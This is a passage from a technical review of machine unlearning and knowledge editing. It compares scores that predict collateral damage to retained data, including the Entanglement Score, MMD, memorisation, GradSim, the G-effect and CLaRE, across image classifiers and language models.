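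$$\mathrm{MMD}^2 = \overline{k(r,r')}+\overline{k(f,f')}-2\,\overline{k(r,f)} .$$

The *sliced Wasserstein distance* measures how far the points of one cloud would have to move to form the other. In one dimension, with sets of equal size, the calculation sorts both sets, pairs their values in order, and averages the squared differences. In many dimensions, it projects both clouds onto many random lines and averages the one-dimensional results. Wybitul and colleagues later used all three scores on language models, with 512 random lines for this one.

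The retained points in this table are always {0, 2}, and the kernel has σ = 1. A higher ES means more entanglement, while higher values of the other two measures mean less.

| Forget points | ES | Squared MMD | Squared Wasserstein distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| {4, 6} | 0.5 | 1.07 | 16 |
| {1, 3} | 8 | 0.22 | 1 |
| {−3, 5} | infinite | 1.06 | 9 |

ES ranks {−3, 5} as the most entangled of the three cases, but MMD and the Wasserstein distance do not. The squared MMD for {−3, 5} is almost the same as for {4, 6}, and its squared Wasserstein distance is about midway between those of the other two cases. MMD and the Wasserstein distance also respond differently when the sets are far apart. If the forget points move from {4, 6} to {40, 42}, the squared MMD rises only from 1.07 to 1.14, because the similarity between the sets was already almost zero, while the squared Wasserstein distance rises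 from 16 to 1,600. MMD is therefore better for measuring how many points have close neighbours in the other set, and the Wasserstein distance is better for measuring how far away the rest are.

MMD depends heavily on the kernel's bandwidth. With a very wide kernel, squared MMD is approximately D²/σ², so it measures only the distance between the means, a limitation it shares with ES. With a very narrow kernel, every point is similar only to itself, and squared MMD is 1/|R| + 1/|F| whatever the data. Zhao and colleagues used MMD to check ES on two datasets, and a poor choice of bandwidth may have made one of the two checks uninformative. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, MMD fell from 0.052 to 0.041 to 0.028 as the ES of the forget set rose from low to medium to high, as expected if the two scores agree. On CIFAR-100, the three values lay between 0.01891 and 0.01893. For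 3,000 forget and 42,000 retained images, a very narrow kernel would give an MMD of 0.01890, the square root of 1/|R| + 1/|F|. The CIFAR-100 values are in the right order, but they are probably almost entirely the result of a kernel that was too narrow.

The sliced distance becomes less sensitive to shifts as the number of dimensions grows. If two clouds differ only by a shift of length D, the average over random lines is D²/d, where d is the number of dimensions. In a model with 1,024 dimensions, a shift of length 1 contributes about 0.001. Neither measure is very sensitive to a few forget examples that lie among retained ones when the rest of the forget set is far away.

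Tang and Khanna added a Wasserstein-based score because ES relies heavily on cluster means. By ES, one of their three forget sets was about three times as entangled as either of the others, but by the Wasserstein score it was only 5% to 11% more entangled.

### The experiment with low, medium and high ES

Zhao and colleagues expected unlearning to be harder when the two sets are more entangled. The formula for ES doesn't say how to build a forget set with a chosen score, so they used a proxy. They ranked all training images by the distance of their hidden states from the overall mean. The 3,000 most distant images became the low-ES forget set. They then moved down the list, taking blocks of 3,000 images, until they had medium and high scores:

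| Data and network | Low ES | Medium ES | High ES |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | 310 | 1,077 | 1,612 |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet-50 | 964 | 2,831 | 3,877 |

They also ran the experiment on Tiny-ImageNet, which has 200 classes, with ResNet-18 and VGG-16. For every method and forget set, they tuned the settings to maximize the "tug-of-war" score (ToW), which is 1 when the unlearned model matches a retrained one in accuracy on the forget, retain and test sets. They ran most methods three times and the relabelling methods (random labels and SalUn) six times.

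The CIFAR-10 results are below. SCRUB trains the model to match the original model on retained images and diverge from it on forget images.

| Method | ToW, low ES | ToW, medium ES | ToW, high ES | Forget accuracy, high ES (%) | Retained accuracy, high ES (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retraining | 1 | 1 | 1 | 77.3 | 100.0 |
| No unlearning | 0.944 | 0.928 | 0.759 | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| SCRUB | 0.944 | 0.939 | 0.920 | 83.0 | 99.9 |
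| Fine-tuning on retained data | 0.952 | 0.923 | 0.908 | 81.3 | 98.4 |
| NegGrad+ | 0.941 | 0.920 | 0.800 | 95.2 | 100.0 |
| Gradient ascent | 0.929 | 0.887 | 0.766 | 96.8 | 97.9 |
| SalUn | 0.783 | 0.656 | 0.618 | 40.7 | 100.0 |
| Random labels | 0.767 | 0.663 | 0.443 | 31.7 | 91.9 |

ToW fell for every method as ES rose, and the relabelling methods had the lowest ToW. Zhao and colleagues suggest that training on a wrong label also changes the model's answers for nearby retained images, which lowers accuracy on the retained data.

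The accuracies only partly support this. With random labels on the high-ES set, retained accuracy was 8 points below retraining, test accuracy 11 points below, and forget accuracy 46 points below. The gap in forget accuracy accounts for most of the poor score. SalUn's retained accuracy on CIFAR-10 rose with ES, from 91.4% to almost 100%, but it forgot too much, getting 40.7% of the forget images right against 77.3% for a retrained model. On the high-ES set of CIFAR-100, it forgot too little, getting 99.2% of the forget images right against 69.8% for retraining.

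The ranking of methods also depends on the measure of forgetting. Zhao and colleagues repeated the CIFAR-10 analysis with a *membership inference attack*, which uses the model's confidence to predict whether an image was in the training data. They replaced forget accuracy in ToW with the share of forget images that the attack classed as unseen. With this change, the two relabelling methods scored higher as ES rose (SalUn went from 0.34 to 0.60 and random labels from 0.17 to 0.56), while all the other methods scored lower.

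### Harder to unlearn, or more to forget?

A more basic problem is that the original model's ToW falls from 0.944 on the low-ES set to 0.759 on the high-ES set before any unlearning, so collateral damage cannot be the cause. The fall comes from the retrained model, which gets 95.1% of the low-ES images right without having seen them but only 77.3% of the high-ES ones. The original model gets all of them right, so an unlearning method has about five points of forget accuracy to remove on the low-ES set and 23 on the high-ES set. On Tiny-ImageNet with ResNet-18, the gap grows from eight points to 62, and the original model's ToW falls from 0.92 to 0.38.

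A fairer test of collateral damage divides the accuracy lost on retained data by the accuracy lost on forget data, both relative to the original model. The accuracies that Zhao and colleagues report give the following values for gradient ascent:

| Data and network | Forget loss, medium ES | Retained loss, medium ES | Ratio | Forget loss, high ES | Retained loss, high ES | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
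| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | 3.7 | 3.5 | 0.94 | 3.2 | 2.1 | 0.64 |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet-50 | 11.7 | 12.7 | 1.09 | 16.5 | 12.9 | 0.78 |
| Tiny-ImageNet, ResNet-18 | 10.2 | 9.0 | 0.89 | 31.9 | 19.5 | 0.61 |
| Tiny-ImageNet, VGG-16 | 11.8 | 9.8 | 0.83 | 6.7 | 2.6 | 0.39 |

In all four settings, unlearning the high-ES set reduced retain accuracy less, per point of forget accuracy lost, than unlearning the medium-ES set did. The low-ES sets provide little evidence because forget accuracy hardly changed in three of the four settings. Some of these averages have confidence intervals wider than ±20 points, so the fall in the ratio from medium to high ES may be noise, but the results show no sign of the rise one would expect if ES predicted collateral damage. An average over the whole retain set could still miss heavier damage among close neighbours of the forget images, like the damage to couches in Dolgova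 and Stich's experiment.

### Memorisation as a second predictor

Zhao and colleagues did study the other obvious explanation, *memorisation*. The memorisation score of a training image is the probability that a model trained on all the data classifies it correctly, minus the probability that a model trained on all the data except that image does. An ordinary picture of a cat scores close to 0, because the model can learn from other pictures of cats. If models get a blurred or mislabelled picture right 100% of the time when they have trained on it and 20% when they haven't, its score is 0.8.

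In the ES experiment, memorisation rose along with entanglement. The average memorisation score in the low, medium and high entanglement sets was 0.08, 0.13 and 0.39 on CIFAR-10, and 0.16, 0.22 and 0.32 on CIFAR-100. The way the sets were built probably explains this. A classifier tends to place the hidden states of typical images far from the overall mean, in the direction of their class, and those of images it is less sure of nearer the middle, between the classes. Distance from the mean therefore partly measures how typical an image is, so the experiment cannot separate the effect of ES from that of memorisation. Separating them would require forget sets with equal memorisation and different ES.

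A second experiment varied memorisation directly. The forget sets were the 3,000 images with the lowest memorisation scores, the 3,000 closest to 0.5 and the 3,000 with the highest. These are the results for CIFAR-10:

| | Low memorisation | Medium memorisation | High memorisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| ES | 21,134 | 32,786 | 14,737 |
| Forget accuracy after retraining | 99.7% | 73.6% | 23.4% |
| ToW, no unlearning | 0.988 | 0.723 | 0.231 |
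| ToW, gradient ascent | 0.938 | 0.738 | 0.325 |
| ToW, NegGrad+ | 0.965 | 0.831 | 0.661 |
| ToW, SalUn | 0.774 | 0.758 | 0.886 |
| ToW, random labels | 0.709 | 0.548 | 0.877 |

For most methods, the most memorised set was the hardest to unlearn, yet it had the lowest ES of the three. The least memorised set had an ES 68 times that of the "low-ES" set from the first experiment, but gradient ascent, NegGrad+ and SCRUB all scored slightly higher on the least memorised set. Across the six CIFAR-10 forget sets, memorisation clearly predicts ToW better than ES does.

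The relabelling methods did best on the most memorised images because they forget aggressively and a retrained model also gets most of these images wrong. This pattern did not hold on CIFAR-100, where SalUn's score fell from 0.964 on the least memorised set to 0.538 on the most memorised, and that of random labels fell from 0.770 to 0.409. Because the methods differ in this way, Zhao and colleagues split a mixed forget set by memorisation and unlearned the parts in turn.

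Memorisation has the same limitation as ES in predicting collateral damage. After gradient ascent on CIFAR-10, retained accuracy was 99.2%, 96.8% and 93.3% for the three sets, and forget accuracy had fallen by 0.8, 7.1 and 14.9 points. The drop in retained accuracy per point of forgetting was therefore no larger for highly memorised images than for the others. Memorisation does, however, predict well how much an unlearning method has to change.

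Memorisation scores take a lot of compute because they require training many models with and without particular images. As a less compute-intensive substitute, Zhao and colleagues use the model's confidence in the correct class, averaged over all passes through the training data. Its rank correlation with memorisation was −0.80 on CIFAR-10 and −0.91 on CIFAR-100, and it took 17% and 8% as much compute as retraining a model once. However, a developer has to record these confidences during the original training or train again to get them.

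### Choices that change the numbers

Each layer of a model can arrange the same inputs differently. Zhao and colleagues measured ES in the penultimate layer of a classifier, where training pulls the classes apart. Wybitul and colleagues used the final layer of a language model. One of the methods they tested, RMU, changed layers 5 to 7 of a 16-layer model, so they measured ES at a layer that RMU did not edit.

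Language models also produce a hidden state for each token, so computing ES requires first reducing each text to one vector. Wybitul and colleagues and Tang and Khanna (2026), in *Contrastive Representation Shaping for LLM Unlearning*, both averaged over all the tokens in each text. The objection to averaging applies here too. Two articles may differ in a few technical terms but share hundreds of common words, so their average hidden states could be close even if the model processes the technical terms quite differently.

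Both language-model studies then scaled every vector to length 1, which stops the overall size of the hidden states from affecting the distances. Without this step, doubling all hidden states would quadruple the squared Wasserstein distance, though it would not change ES. In the toy example with forget points {1, 3}, doubling every number raises squared MMD from 0.22 to 0.80 unless the bandwidth also doubles. Scaling also lets researchers choose sensible bandwidths in advance, since no two unit vectors are more than 2 apart. Wybitul and colleagues added up five kernels with bandwidths from 0.41 to 1.64. But scaling discards any real difference in length between forget and retained hidden states. It might remove some of the contrast between Zhao and colleagues' sets, since they chose the images by distance from the mean.

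ES depends heavily on the size of the forget set. A forget set drawn at random from 45,000 images is as thoroughly mixed with the retain set as possible, but the two sample means still differ a little by chance, and the difference shrinks as the forget set grows. Putting the expected squared difference into the formula gives an ES of about 1,200 for 300 random images and about 12,800 for 3,000. The "high-ES" set of 3,000 CIFAR-10 images had an ES of 1,612, which is higher than the score for 300 random images but far lower than the score for 3,000, so it was much less entangled than a random set of its size. Sampling the same number of examples from every forget set avoids this problem when comparing them. For MMD, the unbiased estimator that Wybitul and colleagues used, which leaves out each point's similarity to itself, averages zero for random sets of any size.

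Raw values of ES also differ widely between studies. Zhao and colleagues measured it in ResNet-50 classifiers for forget sets of low, medium and high memorisation, as did Tang and Khanna. On CIFAR-100, Zhao and colleagues' scores were 30,029, 58,683 and 20,529, while Tang and Khanna's were 32.4, 95.3 and 30.5, between 600 and 930 times smaller. Tang and Khanna's formula leaves out the ½ in the denominator, but that explains only a factor of two. By Zhao and colleagues' scores, the forget sets are more mixed with the retain sets than random draws would be, while by Tang and Khanna's they are far less so. In both studies, ES is highest for medium memorisation and lowest for high memorisation.

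A threshold such as "ES above 1,000 is dangerous" therefore cannot be reused across models. Wybitul and colleagues compared models of the same design on the same texts, and reported the logarithm of each score's ratio to a baseline model's score. On that scale, a fall in ES from 200 to 50 and a fall from 20,000 to 5,000 are both −1.39.

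## Similarity between pairs of examples, by gradient and by hidden state

Scores for pairs of examples can show which retained examples are at risk, unlike a single score for the whole forget set. Much of the evidence on pairwise scores comes from *knowledge editing*, which changes a single fact in a trained model. As in unlearning, a change aimed at one fact can disturb others, but an edit also gives the model a specific new answer, which most unlearning does not.

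### GradSim

If an edit makes Leonardo DiCaprio a citizen of Syria, the model should also start to answer that he speaks Arabic. Qin, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Why Does New Knowledge Create Messy Ripple Effects in LLMs?*, note that editing methods usually get more than 90% of the edited facts right, but struggle to get even half of such consequences right. To explain which facts change along with an edit, they proposed GradSim. For facts x and y with questions q and answers a, it is

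$$\mathrm{GradSim}(x,y) = \cos\big(\nabla_\theta P(a_x\mid q_x),\ \nabla_\theta P(a_y\mid q_y)\big),$$

where P is the probability that the model gives to the answer. The loss is −log P and its gradient is −∇P/P, so the cosine between the two loss gradients is the same. GradSim is therefore the inner product that governs the first small step of gradient ascent, divided by the lengths of the gradients.

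Qin and colleagues edited GPT-2 XL and LLaMA 2 7B with two methods, ROME and MEMIT, and measured whether the answers to related questions changed as they should. GradSim's Pearson correlation with success on these questions was as high as 0.85. The points formed two clusters, which probably correspond to successful and failed edits. Two clusters that lie far apart can produce a high correlation even if GradSim ranks facts poorly within each cluster.

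Gradient similarity also helped to explain some odd errors:

- After the edit, the models completed "Leonardo DiCaprio is not a citizen of" with "Syria". GradSim between facts and their negations was very high.
- Asked which language he speaks, the models often answered "Syria" again. For that question, the wrong answer "Syria" had a much higher GradSim with the edit than the right answer "Arabic" did.
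- When the researchers edited Baichuan, a Chinese and English model, in one language, the change rarely carried over to the other. GradSim between the two versions of a fact was close to zero.

These cases suggest that an edit spreads between facts with similar gradients, whether or not the facts are logically related. Two of the benchmark's six tasks use facts that an edit should leave alone, so they are the closest equivalent of collateral damage and the most relevant to unlearning. On those tasks, Qin and colleagues found no significant correlation between GradSim and the change in the answer's log-probability. They take this as evidence that GradSim matters only where knowledge ought to change. But a developer who wants to predict collateral damage needs a score that works on facts that should stay the same.

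Qin and colleagues interpret similar gradients as a sign that the model stores two facts in the same parameters. As evidence, they phrased one fact in three ways and found that the gradient's size varied across 32 layers of LLaMA 7B in much the same way each time. This is weak evidence, because two gradients can have the same size in every layer and still point in different directions. Qin and colleagues also say that their results are correlations and don't establish a cause.

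### The G-effect

GradSim between two facts is the same whichever unlearning method a developer plans to use. Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking LLM Unlearning Objectives*, brought the method into the calculation by using the gradient of its objective. Their *gradient effect*, or G-effect, at step t is

$$e^{(t)} = \nabla_\theta R(D;\theta_t)^{\top}\,\nabla_\theta L_u(D_f;\theta_t).$$

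L_u is the objective the method minimises on the forget set D_f, and R measures error on some data D, by default as the loss. A small step of size η changes R by about −η times the G-effect, so a negative G-effect means that R increases and performance on D gets worse. A good method has a strongly negative G-effect on the forget set and a G-effect of zero or above on retained data. For gradient ascent, the G-effect is the usual inner product of loss gradients with its sign reversed. *Confess What You Know* (2026) uses this inner product, for whole data sets, to study requests that leave out some of the memorised data or include data the model never saw.

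Wang and colleagues computed the G-effect throughout unlearning runs of about 60 steps on Llama-2-7B, using TOFU, a benchmark of questions about fictitious authors. For gradient ascent, the value on the forget set fell from about zero to −350,000, and the value on retained data followed a similar path. Most of the harm occurred between steps 20 and 40. The effects of earlier steps accumulate, so values near zero late in the run did not mean the model had recovered.

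They attribute the extreme values to a factor of 1/p in the gradient of log p, where p is the probability of a forget token. This factor grows as p falls, but it can't be the whole explanation, because the gradient of p shrinks at the same time. Multiplying the two leaves only the output error at the model's output, a vector whose length is at most √2. Much of the growth must come from other sources, such as how strongly the logits respond to the parameters and how wrong the retained answers have already become. The G-effect before the first step gives little idea of how large it will be later.

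The starting value also can't distinguish some methods from each other. Negative preference optimization (NPO) uses the gradient of gradient ascent, but multiplies each forget example's part by a weight

$$w = \frac{2p^\beta}{p^\beta + p_0^\beta},$$

where p is now the probability of the whole forget text, p₀ is its value in the original model, and β is a setting. Before unlearning, p equals p₀ and w is 1, so the two methods have identical G-effects. If β is 1 and p falls to a tenth of p₀, w drops to 0.18 and the methods diverge. Similarly, a retain term that penalises departures from the original model has no gradient at the start, because the model hasn't departed from it yet. The G-effect can explain why methods differ, but often only after part of the run is complete.

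Wang and colleagues found that individual forget examples with larger weights during NPO runs tended to have little effect on retained data. This weighting helps preserve other knowledge, but those examples also contributed less to forgetting. There were exceptions, including some harmful examples with fairly large weights.

The methods' final results were broadly consistent with their G-effects. In the runs that removed 5% of the authors from Llama-2-7B, Wang and colleagues measured how readily the model could still complete retained answers, on a scale from 0 to 1. The score fell from 0.83 in the original model to 0.03 after gradient ascent, 0.17 after NPO, and 0.47 after a version of gradient ascent that gives less weight to tokens already forgotten. However, these runs included a retain term, which the main G-effect analysis left out, and Wang and colleagues did not calculate how well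 the G-effect predicts final damage. They also acknowledge that the G-effect ignores curvature and takes so much compute that they analysed only one model and forget set in detail.

### CLaRE

Baser, Yildiz and colleagues (2026), in *CLARE-ty Amid Chaos*, proposed a score that needs no gradients. CLaRE is the cosine between two hidden states:

$$\mathrm{CLaRE}(i,j) = \cos\big(h_i^{\mathcal L},\, h_j^{\mathcal L}\big).$$

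To get h for a fact, they give the model a prompt such as "The capital of Denmark is" and take the hidden state at the last token of the subject, "Denmark". The layer 𝓛 is the deepest of those that earlier research linked to storing facts. That research used *causal tracing*, in which researchers add noise to the subject so that the model no longer gives the answer, then restore one hidden state at a time to see which ones bring the answer back. In Llama 3 8B, 𝓛 is layer 9 of 32.

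The CLaRE score doesn't depend on the answer, and sometimes it doesn't depend on the relation either. These models process text from left to right, so the hidden state at the subject can't depend on later words. For example, the prompts "Queen's Park F.C. is associated with the sport of" and "Queen's Park F.C. is headquartered in" have identical hidden states at the subject, so their CLaRE score is 1. The relation can affect the score only when it comes before the subject, as in "The place of birth of Audrey Hepburn is".

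### The comparison with GradSim

Baser and colleagues collected 11,427 facts from three existing datasets. For each of three models, they chose 1,000 pairs of a fact to edit and a control fact that the edit did not target. They applied five editing methods (ROME, MEMIT, PRUNE, RECT and AlphaEdit) and measured in two ways how much the model's output on each control fact changed. The *logit shift* is the length of the difference between the output logits before and after the edit. The *log-probability shift* is the absolute change in the log-probability of the control fact's original answer.

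The rank correlations between each score and the two kinds of shift were as follows, with ranges over the five editing methods:

| Model | Measure of change | GradSim | CLaRE |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT2-XL, 1.5 billion parameters | Logit shift | 0.54–0.56 | 0.85–0.92 |
| GPT2-XL | Log-probability shift | 0.53–0.56 | 0.75–0.82 |
| GPT-J, 6 billion | Logit shift | 0.63–0.69 | 0.86–0.92 |
| GPT-J | Log-probability shift | 0.51–0.60 | 0.80–0.85 |
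| Llama 3, 8 billion | Logit shift | 0.39–0.47 | 0.80–0.88 |
| Llama 3 | Log-probability shift | 0.31–0.47 | 0.70–0.80 |

CLaRE did better in all 30 comparisons, and its lead was largest on Llama 3. Correlations are likely to be lower in practice, for several reasons.

The researchers chose the pairs to cover a wide range of logit shifts, as measured in a trial with AlphaEdit. This can raise a correlation considerably. Suppose that a score has a correlation of 0.5 with the shifts over all possible pairs, and that the shifts in the sample are spread twice as widely. If the relationship is roughly linear, the correlation in the sample is

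$$\frac{2\times 0.5}{\sqrt{1-0.5^2+2^2\times 0.5^2}} \approx 0.76 .$$

A correlation of 0.3 would rise to 0.53 in the same way. The sampling therefore makes the size of the correlations more uncertain than the order of the two scores.

Both measures of change can register shifts that aren't damage. Adding 0.1 to every logit in a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens produces a logit shift of about 22 but doesn't change any probability. The log-probability shift is an absolute value, so it counts a gain in the right answer's probability the same as a loss. Using the absolute value also puts GradSim at a disadvantage, because the sign of a gradient cosine is meaningful. A strongly negative cosine predicts a large change in the opposite direction, but the rank correlation treats it as predicting very little change. Baser and colleagues don't report trying the absolute value of GradSim.

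Their own results are also inconsistent. A separate study of layers used the same models, pairs and editing methods, and reported CLaRE's correlation with the logit shift at the same layer 𝓛. The values should match those in the main comparison, but on Llama 3 they are much lower:

| Editing method | GradSim | CLaRE, main comparison | CLaRE, layer study |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaEdit | 0.44 | 0.88 | 0.65 |
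| MEMIT | 0.44 | 0.85 | 0.64 |
| PRUNE | 0.46 | 0.87 | 0.64 |
| RECT | 0.47 | 0.86 | 0.62 |
| ROME | 0.39 | 0.80 | 0.71 |

No other layer of Llama 3 gave a value close to those in the main comparison. The layer study's values are also lower for all five methods on GPT2-XL, but some are lower and some higher on GPT-J. Baser and colleagues don't explain the difference. CLaRE still beats GradSim in every case with the lower values, but its average lead on Llama 3 falls from 0.41 to 0.21.

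GradSim was also the only baseline. Two facts with the same subject or wording probably have similar hidden states, and an edit to one may well affect the other, so a simple check for shared words might have done well too. Zhao, Mohammadi Amiri and Magdon-Ismail's results on unlearning suggest that some control facts are easily disturbed by any edit, but Baser and colleagues did not test this.

### What a high CLaRE score means

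Baser and colleagues found that control facts changed little when CLaRE was below about 0.7 and much more when it was above. They suggest that 0.7, which corresponds to an angle of about 45 degrees, may mark a boundary in how models organise facts, though this is speculative. The number of facts above this threshold differs greatly between models. The most connected fact in GPT-J, Kate Winslet's citizenship, scores above 0.7 with 1,257 other facts, while the most connected fact in Llama 3, the name of Poland's head of government, does so with only 89.

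The 50 most connected facts in GPT-J are all about actors and singers, while most of those in Llama 3 are about countries. CLaRE may therefore partly measure whether two subjects are the same kind of thing. It could still fail to predict which facts about the same kind of subject will change.

Some pairs with high CLaRE scores did show very little change. When the researchers edited GPT2-XL to change the capital of Denmark from Copenhagen to London, the log-probability of Stockholm as the capital of Sweden moved by only 0.07, although the pair's score was 0.88. Some other changes that the researchers call minimal were larger. An edit to Germany's official language in Llama 3 moved the log-probability of Polish as Poland's official language by 1.43. If the logarithms are natural, the probability rose or fell by a factor of about four.

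Baser and colleagues describe CLaRE as an indicator of risk and their evidence as correlational. Low scores were more reliable than high ones, since few facts with low scores changed much. A developer could therefore use CLaRE to decide which facts to check first, though some facts with high scores may not be affected.

### The choice of layer

CLaRE's correlation with the logit shift at 𝓛 was within 0.9 percentage points of its value at the best layer in all 15 combinations of model and editing method. Baser and colleagues also tried the layer one third of the way through each model, which can be chosen without causal tracing. The correlation there was always within 1.5 points of its value at the best layer.

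The small differences mean a developer can probably skip causal tracing, but they don't show that tracing finds the right place to measure entanglement. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023) found that, after accounting for which layer was edited, causal tracing results explained at most another 3.2% of the variance in the edit's success. The study covers whether edits succeed, not what else they disturb, but it still weakens the argument that the layer where a model stores a fact must be a good place to predict an edit's effects.

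Unlearning may require a different layer. Wang and colleagues found that for gradient ascent on Llama-2-7B, the G-effect was much larger in layers 1 to 11 than in the middle and later layers, and was also large in the output layer. CLaRE's layer 9 in Llama 3 is similarly early. But RMU's G-effect varied greatly depending on which layer's hidden states RMU altered, so one layer is unlikely to suit every method.

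### Time, memory and storage

For one pair of facts in Llama 3, Baser and colleagues report the following costs:

| | GradSim | CLaRE |
|---|---|---|
| Time | 0.92 seconds | 0.31 seconds |
| Peak GPU memory | 91.8 GB | 31.5 GB |
| Storage per fact | 32 GB | 16 kB |

Over seven models, CLaRE was 2.74 times faster on average and used 2.85 times less memory, but the timings are hard to interpret. Comparing two short vectors took 0.1 seconds, as long as running a whole fact through the model, and CLaRE took the same total time on a model with 1.5 billion parameters as on one with 8 billion. The benchmark probably measured a fixed delay at each stage, in which case the real speedup could be quite different.

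The difference in storage matters more when comparing many facts. CLaRE vectors for all 11,427 facts in Llama 3 take up about 190 megabytes, and a GPU can quickly compute the cosines for all 65 million pairs. Storing the full gradients would take about 370 terabytes. A developer could recompute gradients when needed or compress them. Baser and colleagues discuss two compression methods, LoGra and TrackStar, which project gradients into a much smaller space, but they test neither. Both methods would still need a backward pass for every fact.

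### Why the cheaper score might win

CLaRE may predict the effects of edits well because it resembles the calculation that the editing methods perform. ROME treats a weight matrix as a store of *keys* and *values*. The key for a fact is a vector of activations at the last token of the subject, and the value is the output that the matrix produces from it. To change a fact with key k_x, ROME adds a matrix of the form u(C⁻¹k_x)ᵀ, where u is the direction of the desired change and C describes how keys vary in ordinary text. The output for another fact, with key k_y, then changes by

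$$u\,\big(k_x^{\top} C^{-1} k_y\big).$$

At the edited layer, the side effect is proportional to a similarity between the two keys. This has the same form as cross-leverage, with C in place of the curvature of the retained loss. CLaRE compares hidden states at the same token and about the same depth as the keys, rather than the keys themselves. All five editing methods tested belong to the same locate-then-edit family as ROME.

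GradSim, by contrast, covers every parameter in the model, including the many that these methods never change. Suppose every fact's gradient has length 1 in the edited layers and length 3 across the other layers. One pair of facts has a gradient cosine of 0.9 in the edited layers and 0 elsewhere, so its overall cosine is 0.9/10 = 0.09. Another pair has cosines of 0.3 and 0.1, for an overall cosine of (0.3 + 9 × 0.1)/10 = 0.12. GradSim gives the second pair the higher score, although the first pair's gradients are far more alike in the edited layers. Computing GradSim from the edited layers alone would be a fairer comparison, but Baser and colleagues didn't include it.

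The control fact's answer can also make GradSim misleadingly low. In a model's last layer, GradSim depends on the control fact's own output error, but the logit shift from one step of gradient ascent doesn't. If two facts have nearly identical hidden states but unrelated answers, such as Paris and Copenhagen, their output errors may be almost perpendicular. Their gradients in that layer are then almost perpendicular too, so the layer adds almost nothing to GradSim even when the logit shift is large.

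*What Will My Model Forget?* (2024) provides further evidence that representations can replace gradients in this kind of prediction. It forecasts which earlier examples a language model will get wrong after researchers correct one of its errors. The underlying formula requires inner products of gradients, but the paper approximates them using representations that a language model learns for this purpose. CLaRE uses existing hidden states without further training.

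These arguments apply less well to gradient ascent and NPO, which usually change every layer. They may apply better to RMU, which changes only a few layers, but RMU does not install a new answer. So CLaRE's success with edits doesn't show which score would work better for unlearning.

### Similarity in unlearning experiments

Evidence from unlearning itself supports the same conclusion as CLaRE but is much weaker. *GONE* (2026) compared retained facts by their average cosine similarity to the facts being forgotten. After unlearning, the probability of the right answer differed by 10% between the most and least similar quarters of the retained facts. Some of this gap may have existed before unlearning, since the comparison uses only the probabilities afterward. But the method also gives extra protection to the facts most at risk, which may have made the gap smaller.

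Su and colleagues give rank correlations for sets of 50 passages rather than pairs of facts. They used a separate text-embedding model to turn each passage into a vector, then predicted damage to Llama-3.1-8B from the relation between the two sets' average vectors. On topics the predictor had not seen, the correlation was 0.43 for gradient ascent, 0.35 for NPO and 0.60 for UNDIAL. All three are well below CLaRE's correlations in the main comparison, but the data, similarity measure and type of intervention differ, so the gap can't show how much worse CLaRE would do on unlearning. The correlations do show that similarity between texts can predict some of the damage without access to the model's own hidden states.

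### One step on a copy of the model

Developers can also measure the first effects of unlearning directly. Dolgova and Stich did this to decide how many neighbouring pictures to use when training their local teacher, the small network that supplies targets for the forget data. The procedure has four steps:

1. Average the normalised hidden states of the forget pictures.
2. Sort the retained pictures into bins by their cosine similarity to that average.
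3. Copy the model and take one step of gradient ascent on the forget set.
4. Compare the copy's accuracy in each bin with the original model's.

Accuracy fell disproportionately in the bins with the highest similarity. Dolgova and Stich used this result and two other checks on the teacher's predictions to choose a similarity threshold of about 0.75, which selected roughly 1,000 pictures similar to the deleted couches.

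The trial requires the gradient on the forget set and a forward pass for each retained picture. Computing GradSim for every retained picture would also require a backward pass for each one, which is 49,750 backward passes in the couch experiment. The trial can capture harm to well-fitted examples, which the gradient misses. Because the trial measures the loss of accuracy in each bin, it can also show whether similarity is a useful guide for that model.

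However, accuracy is a coarse measure for such a small change. A picture counts as damaged only if the model's answer becomes wrong, so accuracy doesn't register a shift that only makes the model less sure. The change in loss would be a more sensitive measure. Dolgova and Stich tried the procedure only on image classifiers, and they didn't report how well the damage after one step predicts the damage at the end of a run.

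A one-step trial can also be misleading about what happens later, since some retained examples improve at first and then get worse. It can't distinguish gradient ascent from NPO, because their first steps are the same, and it can't show the benefit of a retain term that has no gradient at the start. A longer trial would help with these problems but save less compute, since ten steps would already be a sixth of one of Wang and colleagues' unlearning runs on TOFU.

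## Predictors from wording, popularity, knowledge graphs and circuits

An embedding score requires access to a model's hidden states, so it is worth using only if it predicts unlearning damage better than simpler information does. Simpler predictors include how much wording a retained question shares with the forget set and how often the fact to be removed appears in the training data. Researchers have also tried graphs of the names that appear together in a text, and *circuits*, the connections inside a model that matter most for a given answer. None of the studies in this section compared its predictor with the Entanglement Score or CLaRE on the same unlearning runs, so they provide baselines for an embedding score but don't show whether it beats them.

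### Shared wording

Chang and Lee (2025), in *Which Retain Set Matters for LLM Unlearning?*, unlearned facts about ten famous people from Llama-3-8B-Instruct and compared the damage to three groups of retained questions. If the forget set contains a question about when J. K. Rowling was born, the *entity* group might include a question about Emma Watson, who is closely linked to Rowling. The *domain* group might include one about Mark Twain, who was also a writer. The *same-wording* group contains questions about when unrelated people, such as Nelson Mandela, were born.

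To build the same-wording group, they had GPT-4o replace names, dates and titles in the forget questions with a placeholder, and then compared the results with

$$\text{similarity} = 1 - \frac{\text{number of single-character edits that turn one question into the other}}{\text{length of the longer question}} .$$

Chang and Lee kept clusters of at least three forget questions with similarities of 0.75 or more, and filled the placeholders with new names. Questions in the other two groups could have a similarity of at most 0.4 to the forget questions. They call this similarity "syntactic", but it measures shared characters. "When was {X} born?" and "Where was {X} born?" differ by two edits and score 0.89. "When was {X} born?" and "When did {X} die?" have the same grammar but score only 0.61, which is below the 0.75 cutoff.

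They used four methods without a retain term, tuned to forget by similar amounts: gradient ascent, NPO, training the model to answer "I don't know", and direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains it to prefer such a refusal to the original answer. Their measure of performance averages four scores between 0 and 1, including overlap with the right answer and the probability of that answer. It fell by the following percentages:

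| Method | Entity | Domain | Same wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 42 | 43 | 51 |
| NPO | 43 | 43 | 52 |
| "I don't know" | 72 | 74 | 77 |
| DPO | 76 | 70 | 82 |

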